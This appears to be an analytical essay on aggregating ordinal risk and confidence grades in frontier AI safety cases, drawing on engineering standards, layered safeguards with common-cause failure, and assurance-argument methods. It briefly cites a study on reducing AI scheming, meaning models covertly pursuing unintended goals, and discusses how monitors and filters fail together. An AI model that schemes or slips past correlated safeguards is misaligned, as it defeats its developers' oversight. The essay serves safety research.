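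Dubois and colleagues ask which probabilities avoid the paradox. They start from a very weak standard, on which a person believes whatever is more likely than its opposite. They then require that anyone who believes two claims also believe that both are true, whatever new information arrives. Only probabilities with a big-stepped ordering meet this requirement. A lottery is the extreme opposite, since all its outcomes are equally likely. Dubois and colleagues conclude that people can safely reason with accepted beliefs where some outcomes are clearly normal. For example, planes usually do not crash and houses usually do not collapse.

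This is a good defence of everyday reasoning, but it helps safety cases less than it might seem to. It is normal for an AI agent to complete a task without disaster, in the same sense that it is normal for a plane to land safely, so it is reasonable to believe that the next task will go well. But a safety case has to establish how small the remaining chance of disaster is. Aviation engineers also believe that planes usually land safely, and they still set numerical limits on failures. When there are many similar routes to harm, all unlikely, none stands out as the normal way for things to go wrong, so this part of the problem looks much more like a lottery.

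### Ranking functions

A theory by the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, dating from 1982, keeps the max rule for "or" but treats "and" more like probability. Spohn's ranking functions give each state a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity, for how strongly a person disbelieves it. At least one state has rank 0, which means that the person doesn't disbelieve it at all. The rank of an event, written κ, is the lowest rank among its states, which leads to these rules:

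κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A)

A lower rank means a likelier event, so the minimum in the first rule is the rank of the likelier event, just as the max rule takes the higher grade of likelihood. If A and B are independent, the second rule adds their ranks.

Adding the ranks makes sense if they are orders of magnitude, because it is then equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, if rank 2 means about 1 in 100 and rank 3 means about 1 in 1,000, two independent events with these ranks both happen about 1 time in 100,000, which is rank 5.

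The rule for "or" is less accurate. Dubois and Fargier explain that ranks can represent the orders of magnitude of "non-standard" probabilities, which may be infinitely small. If each step between ranks is infinitely large, a million routes of rank 4 never add up to one route of rank 3, and the rule is exact. If each step is a factor of ten, ten routes of rank 4 add up to one of rank 3. A developer could choose larger steps, such as a factor of 1,000, so that it takes a thousand routes to move up a grade. But one grade would then run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, which is probably too wide to support a decision about deployment.

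A better method would keep the factor of ten between ranks and carry, as in ordinary addition. Suppose a developer has eight routes of rank 4 and thirty of rank 5. The thirty count as three of rank 4, which makes eleven. Ten of those count as one of rank 3, with one left over. The total is therefore up to 1.1 in 1,000, which is rank 3, while Spohn's rule for "or" would give rank 4. If each rank covers a range of probabilities, the developer can get an upper limit by using the top of each range.

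Adding and carrying both rely on more than the order of the grades. Suppose one attack requires two independent events of ranks 1 and 3, and another requires two of rank 2. Both attacks have rank 4. If someone relabels ranks 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 4, which keeps their order, the first attack has rank 5 and the second still has rank 4. The comparison is meaningful only if each step up in rank multiplies the likelihood by the same factor. A developer who adds ranks must therefore defend the claim that the step from "very low" to "low" is the same multiple as the step from "low" to "moderate", and must separately justify treating the events as independent.

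That is a substantial claim, but much weaker than an exact probability for each route. An expert who can't choose between 2 in 10,000 and 4 in 10,000 may still have good reasons to rule out 1 in 100. For a safety case with many routes, I expect rough orders of magnitude to be worth the extra judgement, because without them the developer cannot put an upper limit on the total risk.

### How engineering standards treat the total

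Safety engineers face the same problem, because they have long kept lists of hazards with a grade for each. The UK Ministry of Defence states in its guidance that grading tables consider safety issues one at a time and so do not help people understand the overall risk. It also says that two systems graded with the same table may not be comparable, partly because they can have different numbers of possible accidents. If people compared only the highest grades, a system with fifty possible accidents in that grade would look the same as a system with two.

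The guidance gives no formula for the total. It tells engineers not to use the tables to check whether a system meets a numerical target, and not to rely on them alone for complex or high-consequence issues. For those issues, it refers them to more detailed methods, including fault trees, which trace how combinations of smaller failures could cause an accident.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a generic method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Clemens notes that many system safety techniques produce a list of separate hazards with a subjective risk for each. Clemens argues that because the hazards tend to be independent, the total risk of the system is roughly the sum of their risks.

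Adding is a much better default than taking the maximum, and it doesn't always require the hazards to be independent. If "risk" means expected harm, such as expected deaths per year, the total is the sum of the expected harms from each hazard, even if the hazards are related, provided that no death is counted twice. If it means the chance of at least one accident, the sum of the hazards' probabilities is always an upper limit, and it is a close estimate when the hazards are independent and rare. Either way, the engineer needs a number, or at least an upper limit, for each hazard.

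## Several safeguards: taking the lowest grade

A route to harm often has several safeguards against it. A model may refuse a dangerous request, an automatic filter may block the model's answer, and a person may review the user's account. If each safeguard can stop the harm on its own, the harm happens only when all of them fail. The min rule gives this joint failure the lowest of the safeguards' failure grades, so the safeguard least likely to fail determines the grade.

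If the individual grades are correct, the min rule never understates the chance that all the safeguards fail together, so it errs in the opposite direction from the max rule for routes. The chance of joint failure can't exceed the chance that the best safeguard fails, however the failures are related. This is the upper Fréchet bound for "and", and possibility theory has a matching inequality for grades.

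However, each grade has to describe the kind of attempt being assessed, because a filter that misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests from ordinary users may miss many more from skilled attackers. A safeguard also counts only on routes where it operates. For example, a filter on public conversations does not reduce the risk from company staff who use the model without it.

### Three safeguards and a shared cause

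If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Under the min rule, the estimate is still 1 in 10, which is a hundred times too high, or two grades on an order-of-magnitude scale. A developer could remove two of the safeguards without changing the grade, so the rule could discourage developers from adding backups.

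Now add a shared cause that defeats all three safeguards 1 time in 50. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the other 49 cases out of 50, the safeguards fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

This is about 1 in 48, or 21 times the original figure, though each safeguard's failure rate has risen only slightly, from 10% to 11.8%. A developer who measured these rates separately and multiplied them would get about 1 in 600, which is 13 times too low. The min rule would give 11.8%, which is nearly six times too high. In this example the min rule is closer to the truth than multiplication, and it overstates the risk rather than understating it.

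The shared cause accounts for about 95% of the joint failures. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the joint failure rate only from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to about 1.1%.

Safeguards can also fail together without a single event that defeats them all. Suppose each of three safeguards fails on 5% of ordinary attempts but on 55% of difficult ones, and one attempt in ten is difficult. Each still fails 10% of the time on average. Even if the failures are independent within each group, all three fail on about 1.7% of attempts, because the same attempts are difficult for every safeguard.

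### How engineers give credit for layers

Chemical plants use layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies failure probabilities. Suppose a fault would make a tank overflow once every ten years without safeguards. An operator who hears an alarm fails to prevent the overflow 1 time in 10, and an automatic valve fails 1 time in 100. The estimated frequency of an overflow is then once every 10,000 years. The analyst may count the alarm and the valve as two layers only if they are independent of each other and of the original fault. They don't qualify if both rely on the same sensor.

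Multiplying failure rates can also greatly reduce the testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate failure rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the whole system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as much data.

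Without independence, those same rates allow the system to fail up to 3 times in 1,000, about 270 times as often. Because two failures are enough to cause harm, the adjusted min rule takes the lower grade in each pair of sensors, then the highest of those grades. This gives the middle grade, 2 in 1,000, which is below the possible 3 in 1,000, so the ordinal rule is no longer guaranteed to be cautious when the system depends on a vote.

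The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, divides failure probabilities into safety integrity levels, or SILs. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these bands for systems that act on demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
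| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Two independent SIL 2 safeguards would fail together less than 1 time in 10,000, which is good enough for SIL 4. The min rule would leave the pair at SIL 2. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill recalls being told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", which follows neither from multiplying the failure probabilities nor from the min rule. He calls such general statements dangerous. He also warns that anyone who subtracts powers of ten to work out how reliable a protection system must be needs a very strong argument that it fails independently of the equipment it protects.

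Redmill notes that the 1996 version of the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 did allow components to be combined to reach a higher SIL, under strict conditions. Two independent SIL 3 components could provide a SIL 4 function if the part that combined them was itself SIL 4. That part needs the full level because its failure could defeat both components at once.

The standard also limited how much credit a single safeguard could receive, however reliable its developer thought it was. One SIL 4 function could not lower a failure probability below "remote", so the developer had to add a second function to reduce a catastrophic risk from "probable" to "improbable". This seems a sensible precaution against overconfidence in one safeguard, and unlike the min rule, it gives the developer a reason to build a backup.

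### Adding ranks and splitting levels in cars

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (the least demanding) to D. Engineers choose a level by rating three things: the severity of the possible injuries (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The levels for the worst severity, S3, are as follows.

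| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | none | none | A |
| E2 | none | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the standard's full table. Each entry can be found by adding the three ranks. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while lower totals give no integrity level. For example, S3, E2 and C3 add up to 8, so the level is B.

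If the ranks are orders of magnitude, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, as with Spohn's ranking functions. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* reports that the standard describes neighbouring exposure and controllability classes as an order of magnitude apart. The standard doesn't specify whether this means a factor of two or ten, but its examples suggest ten. For instance, one exposure class covers less than 1% of operating time and the next 1% to 10%.

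Including severity in the sum treats one step up in severity as equivalent to a tenfold increase in exposure. This is a further judgement, because accident statistics alone can't establish how much worse one injury is than another.

By default, an ISO 26262 requirement that serves several safety goals takes the highest level among them, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). But engineers may split a requirement between redundant parts with lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits: D into C and A or into B and B, C into B and A, and B into A and A. Any level may also be split into one part at the same level and another with only ordinary quality management.

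If ordinary quality management counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the parts of every split add up to the original level. The splits therefore follow the same pattern as multiplying failure probabilities, although the standard doesn't attach a single failure probability to each level. Splitting can also save money, because lower levels require less rigorous development. This gives a manufacturer a reason to conclude that two parts are independent.

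Werling and colleagues give two important conditions for a split. The parts must be "sufficiently independent", and each must meet the original safety requirement by itself. BMW's sensor channels could not meet the second condition because each would sometimes miss an obstacle, so each had to keep the original integrity level despite the redundancy. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard and suggest that a revision could allow a numerical analysis instead.

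This condition would be hard for AI safeguards to meet. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous answers is useful, but it doesn't meet a requirement to block them all. If a frontier AI standard copied ISO 26262 exactly, using three such filters might not justify any reduction in level, even if their failures were independent.

### Criticisms of integrity levels

An integrity level is normally a target, and reaching it is hard to prove. Hardware components wear out at rates that engineers can often measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. Standards therefore use the level to set how rigorous the development process should be. Redmill cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn that following the process for a level does not prove that the system has reached it.

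The same level can also mean different things. Redmill compares IEC 61508, which based levels on the required risk reduction, with a motor industry guideline that based them on how well people could control the vehicle after a failure. Defence Standard 00-56 used both the severity of an accident and the probability of failure. A supplier who advertises "a SIL 3 pump" names neither the standard nor the use, and the pump may be safe in one system but dangerous in another.

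Safeguards can create their own hazards, which a reliability level may hide. Redmill gives the example of a fire system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. An automatic control could likewise cause harm by wrongly stopping an AI system that a hospital depends on.

Werling and colleagues criticise the automotive levels in particular. ISO 26262 implies the same acceptable risk for each hazard however many hazards there are, so it doesn't control the total risk. Its table can also be a poor guide to the performance required. In one of their illustrative scenarios, a car must not fail to avoid a partly blocked lane more than once in two million encounters, yet the table assigns only level B.

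### Integrity levels for frontier AI

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues proposed research into equivalent standards for frontier AI. They see possible parallels in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for dangerous model abilities. They want industry standards for the individual hazards that such levels cover, and think such standards could make developers' safety processes and measurements clearer. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels and don't present a worked scheme.

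The parallel is limited. An engineer using IEC 61508 calculates how much a safeguard must reduce risk by comparing the risk without it to the risk that people will tolerate. A capability threshold gives neither figure. Two developers could apply the same protections at the same threshold but need very different reductions in risk, because one has far more users or gives its model more access to important systems.

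Feakins and colleagues also describe a sequence of safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer first trains the model on human preferences, then adds guardrails, then uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Each step is meant to reduce the risk left by the previous ones. Feakins and colleagues don't discuss whether the safeguards fail independently, and two of the three work by training the same model. The example therefore supports using several safeguards but doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

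They mention a separate result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming here means a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. SIL 1 begins at roughly a tenfold reduction. But this reduction was measured in tests, and it would support an integrity level only if the safeguard performed similarly where people relied on it.

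I would support a narrower version of the proposal, in which a standard specifies the required risk reduction for each route to harm and the evidence a developer needs to claim that reduction. Adding only the letters or numbers would give developers another ordinal scale, which would be misleading because it would resemble engineering standards without the experience behind them.

### Evidence that AI safeguards fail independently

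A developer can begin by looking for what the safeguards share. A model and the monitor that watches it might come from the same base model, have been trained on the same data, or depend on the same computer system. The same team may also have designed both and overlooked the same danger in each. Werling and colleagues describe training BMW's camera, radar and lidar channels on separate datasets, and checking the training tools for errors that could affect safety. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on checking the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while they run.

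Using different designs helps, but it doesn't prove independence. Werling and colleagues point out that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road more slippery. Rain therefore makes both the sensors and the brakes perform worse, even though they are different systems. Werling and colleagues recommend including even a weak influence in the analysis if it affects several redundant parts.

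The most direct evidence would come from testing every safeguard on the same attempts, including those another safeguard has already stopped. In the earlier example with a shared cause, each safeguard fails on 11.8% of attempts. About 16 attempts in 10,000 would get past all three if the failures were independent, but the actual number would be about 210. A moderately large test could therefore show that multiplying the failure rates gives far too low a figure.

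Developers can also measure how often each safeguard fails on the attempts that got past the earlier ones. In the same example, the first safeguard fails on 11.8% of all attempts, the second on 25% of those that got past the first, and the third on 70% of those that got past both. Multiplying these rates gives the correct total of 2.1%. This method doesn't assume independence, and it shows that the third safeguard adds much less protection than its separate test result suggests.

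Tests can reveal a shared cause of failure only if it occurs during testing. Werling and colleagues use simulated data to show why testers should vary conditions together. When they changed one condition at a time, they missed an effect of an obstacle's orientation that appeared only at higher speeds, even after 100 trials. They found it in 96 trials with a design that covered all the combinations. For AI safeguards, the relevant conditions might include the type of task and the tools available to the model. People who didn't build the safeguards should choose some of the tests, because the builders may overlook the same problems in testing that they overlooked in the design.

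Very low failure rates remain hard to establish. To be 95% confident that all the safeguards fail together less than 1 time in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 representative attempts without a joint failure. Attackers may also change their methods, so old results may not apply to current attempts.

Records from actual use can add to the evidence, since each time a later safeguard catches something an earlier one missed, the developer learns how the two work together. But an attempt that gets past every safeguard may leave no record, so a developer who counts only the failures it notices could underestimate how often all the safeguards fail together.

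## Confidence passed up an argument

Test results and operating records directly support only the lowest-level claims in a safety case. To support the top claim, that the model is safe enough, a developer has to pass confidence up through several layers of argument. If each claim has only a grade of confidence, using the min rule again to give each conclusion the lowest grade among its premises can dangerously overstate confidence in the conclusion.

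### The weakest-link rule

Suppose a conclusion depends on twenty premises all being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The min rule gives the conclusion the confidence of its least certain premise, which is 95%. If the premises are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is about 36%. If they may be dependent, that chance could be as low as zero (the lower Fréchet bound), because the twenty 5% chances of error can add up to 100%.

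| Premises, each at 95% | Min rule | If independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

Doubts about premises combine like routes to harm, since one false premise is enough to break the argument. Choosing the lowest confidence is the same as choosing the highest doubt, so the weakest-link rule is the max rule for routes, and it also doesn't account for how doubts accumulate. For safeguards, the min rule gives the highest possible chance that all of them fail, which is a bad outcome, whereas for premises it gives the highest possible chance that all of them are true, which is a good one.

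As with routes, the rule works well when one premise is much weaker than the rest, or when the premises all hold or all fail together. For example, all twenty might rely on the same test data, and the only real worry might be that the data are corrupt.

To be 95% confident in a conclusion with twenty independent premises, a developer needs about 99.7% confidence in each. Guaranteeing 95% without assuming independence requires 99.75% in each. The min rule requires only 95% in each, which allows about twenty times as much doubt about each premise.

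### Premises that do different jobs

The weakest-link rule also assumes that the conclusion needs every premise. Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the notation leaves experts to judge whether all the smaller goals are required. If two goals are alternative lines of support for the same claim, the rule gives a silly result, because adding a good but weaker line of evidence would lower confidence in the claim.

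Bloomfield and Rushby treat these cases separately in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and that no objections, which they call defeaters, remain unanswered. The assessor calculates confidence only after these checks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with three subclaims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, in which confidence in the conclusion depends heavily on how the subclaims support it.

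| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, nothing known about dependence | One minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others do | Highest | 90% |
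| Independent lines of support for one claim | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

In the third row, the second subclaim has an 89% chance of being true if the first is, and the third has a 95% chance if the first two are. In the fourth row, the three subclaims cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk. The min rule would give 80% in every row. With only the three grades, a reader couldn't tell whether 80% was far too high or far too low.

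Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the calculations in the first two rows for general use, because they found that confidence at the top of an argument always came out very low, whatever the argument's shape. This is a weak reason to abandon a calculation, since a long argument that needs many independent, slightly doubtful premises deserves little confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using both calculations to find places that need more investigation.

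The weighted average deserves more suspicion. In another of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding subclaims. The average is 90.5%. But if the conclusion is that the system handles all three, its probability can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. An average makes sense if exactly one part will matter, as when the parts are different weather conditions and the claim concerns a single flight. Otherwise it seems to measure how much of the risk the argument covers, not the chance that the conclusion is true.

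To combine independent lines of support, the method relies on a side-claim that they are independent. If an assessor is 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident because of a separate analysis, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence in the side-claim. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Their calculation assumes that no confidence remains if the side-claim is false, even though the tests would still support the claim.

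### Belief functions and ordinal capacities

Dempster-Shafer theory, like possibility theory, separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it, but it uses numerical weights. An assessor divides a total weight of 1 among "true", "false" and "either", giving "either" any weight that the evidence doesn't justify putting on "true" or "false" alone. The belief in a claim is the weight on "true", and its plausibility is 1 minus the weight on "false".

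*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) used this theory to define confidence in a safety claim and a network of probabilities to pass that confidence up the argument. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet go further in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (2024). They write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and put uncertainty on each expression, which gives an explicit formula for the conclusion. They also develop a purely qualitative alternative. Their work is unusually relevant to ordinal grades because it offers both quantitative and qualitative calculations for the same kind of argument.

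An invented argument shows how the two kinds can work. The conclusion is that a model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Premise A is that the model failed a set of test tasks, and premise B is that those tasks cover what a novice would need. Two expressions link them to the conclusion:

- If A and B are both true, the conclusion is true.
- If A is false, the conclusion is false.

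No expression links B being false to the conclusion being false. If the tasks leave something out, the conclusion loses its support, but the model may still be harmless.

Suppose the assessors give A a weight of 0.8 for true and 0.1 for false, and B 0.6 for true and 0.1 for false. They give each of the linking expressions a weight of 0.8. The rest is uncommitted. Dempster's rule for combining independent judgements multiplies the weights and adds up the combinations that imply the same thing:

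1. The conclusion follows only if A, B and the first expression all hold, so the belief in it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384.
2. Its opposite follows if A is false and the second expression holds, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
3. The remaining 0.536 is uncommitted.

The evidence therefore gives the conclusion a belief of 38% and a plausibility of 92%. Most of the doubt comes from missing evidence, so better tests might remove it.

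The qualitative version uses a capacity, which grades each set of possibilities and never grades a set lower than one of its subsets. An ordinal calculation can take the lowest grade where the numerical version multiplies, and the highest where the numerical version adds. If 0.8 counts as "high", 0.6 as "medium" and 0.1 as "low", support for the conclusion is the lowest of high, medium and high, which is medium. Support for its opposite is the lower of low and high, which is low.

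A capacity can give some support to both a claim and its opposite, whereas necessity can give some certainty to at most one of them. Capacities therefore suit safety cases in which the evidence conflicts.

The two versions react very differently when the argument changes.

| Change to the argument | Numerical belief | Ordinal support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | medium |
| Raise A from high to full (1.0) | 48% | medium |
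| Raise B from medium to high | 51% | high |
| Add five more necessary premises, all high | 13% | medium |

The disagreement is worst in the last row, where the numerical belief falls by two-thirds but the ordinal grade doesn't change because none of the new premises is weaker than B. An assessor could add any number of premises at "high" without lowering the conclusion's grade.

The numerical version has its own problem, because its numbers usually start out as words. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, an earlier paper on the qualitative approach, says the numbers in such methods are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". The choice of encoding can decide which argument looks stronger. Suppose one argument has premises graded medium and full, another has two graded high, and the links are certain. If high is encoded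 as 0.8 and medium as 0.6, the second argument is stronger, by 0.64 to 0.6. If medium is encoded as 0.7 instead, the first is stronger, by 0.7 to 0.64. In the ordinal version, the second argument is stronger under both encodings.

How experts give their opinions therefore matters. Idmessaoud and colleagues use an elicitation model to turn experts' answers into numbers, and adapt it for the qualitative version. In an older method by Cyra and Górski, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, experts choose from a 24-point scale that combines a decision about the claim with their confidence in that decision. One could convert such an answer into numbers by using the confidence to set how much weight to commit and the decision to divide that weight between true and false. An expert who leans nine to one towards accepting a claim, but has only enough evidence to commit half the weight, would assign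 0.45 to true, 0.05 to false and 0.5 to either. Experts can't divide an ordinal grade nine to one, so they would have to grade the support for and against the claim separately.

Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster-Shafer theory is plausible for weighing evidence but a poor fit for the argument above the evidence, where the reasoning should be logical. They note that researchers have questioned Dempster's rule and proposed many replacements. The qualitative version avoids the arithmetic, but an assessor must still decide which logical expressions link the premises to the conclusion, and choosing the wrong ones will produce a wrong answer in either version.

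### Graydon and Holloway's tests

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Most people who propose such a technique show that it gives a sensible answer in one example, which Graydon and Holloway thought proved very little. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to look for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Only two of the proposals came with any empirical assessment.

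Bloomfield and Rushby defend their own method by going through the main kinds of counterexample. The min rule was not among the twelve techniques, but the same tests are easy to apply to it.

Suppose an argument has nineteen premises at 95% confidence and one at 5%. Averaging gives 90.5%, so a reviewer could accept an argument with a premise that is almost certainly false. The min rule handles this case correctly because it gives 5%.

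Dividing a premise into smaller ones can raise the average confidence. With one premise at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. If someone divides the stronger premise into ten premises at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. The min rule gives 50% in both cases.

In one published technique, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. If confidence that the system handles the listed hazards is 90%, the min rule gives 90% confidence in safety before the cut and 0.01% after it.

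One technique worked roughly like multiplication, so adding a few premises or slightly weakening one sharply lowered the result. Under the min rule, the number of premises doesn't affect the result.

The min rule therefore does well on these tests, and better than several more elaborate techniques. But most of the tests check whether a method hides a single serious weakness, which the min rule never does. It handles many small doubts badly because it ignores their combined effect, and the last test scores this as a strength. If twenty premises are all necessary and independent, the sharp drop in confidence from multiplying them is correct.

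Suppose an argument has twenty independent premises, each held at 95%. Raising nineteen of them to 99.9% raises the chance that all are true from 36% to 93%, but the result under the min rule stays at 95%. Splitting a premise can also improve the result without new evidence, as splitting a route can under the max rule. Replacing a premise held at 60% with its ten independent parts, each held at 95%, would raise the result to 95%.

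Bloomfield and Rushby answer the first test by saying that nobody would judge such a weak premise to be true, so the argument would fail the logical check before any calculation. That answer is reasonable for a premise at 5%, but it leaves open how much doubt the logical check allows. Twenty premises could each seem true to a reasonable reviewer and still leave a lot of doubt about the conclusion.

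Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a technique might fail in one case and still do better on average than the alternatives, but say its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. Supporters of the weakest-link rule should have to provide the same kind of evidence. The rule is simpler than the numerical techniques and so easier to check, but that isn't evidence that its results predict which safety arguments will turn out to be wrong.

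### Keeping the words

Some recent methods avoid turning every judgement into a number. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, use only "false", "uncertain" and "true". An assessor may call a claim true or false only with strong knowledge, which requires four things:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and the assessor has looked for evidence against it.
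- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognised, or independent experts have approved them.

An assessor without strong knowledge may still treat a claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it fails. Every other claim is uncertain.

If values are ordered from false up to true, a claim joined by "and" takes the lowest value of its parts, and one joined by "or" takes the highest. Justifications for a step in the argument follow a different rule. If the justification is true, the conclusion takes the value of its supporting claims. Otherwise the conclusion is uncertain, even if those claims are false, because nobody knows whether the step is valid. Taking the lowest value would make the conclusion false in that case, which would treat a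 bad argument as evidence of danger.

Hafver and colleagues apply the method to a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts on a set of test images. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection came out as uncertain. In a frontier AI safety case, capability tests could easily leave a similar gap between the test tasks and real use.

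Hafver and colleagues think assessors should reject any argument with remaining uncertainty, which is stricter than accepting a "medium" for the top-level claim. But "true" here means strongly supported, so small doubts can still accumulate. Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025), a small programming language for assessing confidence, has more grades. It represents words such as "high" as fuzzy sets on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, any confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 definitely counts as high, and values slightly outside this range count partly. Users write a rule for each step of the argument, such as "if the first piece of evidence is medium, the conclusion is medium". A reviewer can read and object to such a rule more easily than a formula full of weights.

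Certus has one built-in rule, called FUSE, which scores the seven grades from "zero" to "certain" as 0 to 6, averages the scores and rounds down. Medium (3) and very low (1) average to 2, which is low. This has the same problem as other averages of ordinal grades, and the rule would fail Graydon and Holloway's first test. Nineteen premises at "very high" and one at "zero" average 4.75, which rounds down to "high". Users can write a min rule instead, but then many small doubts don't add up to a larger one.

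Bloomfield and Rushby have a better verbal scale for the doubts that remain at the end of an assessment, because its definitions account for the number of doubts. A "minor" doubt is acceptable by itself, but many together might not be: "10 might be OK, but not 100". A group of minor doubts is "manageable" if its combined effect is small enough. A doubt is "negligible" only if many similar doubts would not matter even together. An assessor still needs some idea of magnitude to use these grades, but must also consider the total. A developer could define "very low" for routes to harm in the same way.

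Practitioners also seem to prefer words. In interviews with 19 of them, the most common ways to assess confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They had concerns about numerical methods. The barriers they named to assessing confidence by any method were extra work, poor guidance, subjectivity and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. The sample is too small to establish what the whole profession does, and a preference for words doesn't show that verbal assessments are accurate. Still, a frontier developer that chose an elaborate calculation would have little experience from other industries to draw on.

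### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. They found that, in a small fragment with seven components, each component needed about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%. Assuming that the components were independent made almost no difference to this figure. Under the min rule, each component would need only 95%, which allows seven times as much doubt about each one.

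They expected such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a whole safety case. Their estimates for one part of the template show how far short a developer might fall. The claim is that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a novel cyberattack. It has three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Confidence |
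|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 56% |

The guaranteed minimum is zero, and the product is about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example and concluded that the product is exact, because each subclaim is implicitly conditional on the previous step succeeding. The min rule gives 48%, more than twice as much. It also makes detection look like the main problem, but even perfect detection would raise the true figure only to 45%.

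Estimating the inputs is at least as difficult as the calculation. Outsiders can't easily reproduce one expert's estimate, so Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. They used language models as the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and might make the reasoning more transparent. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

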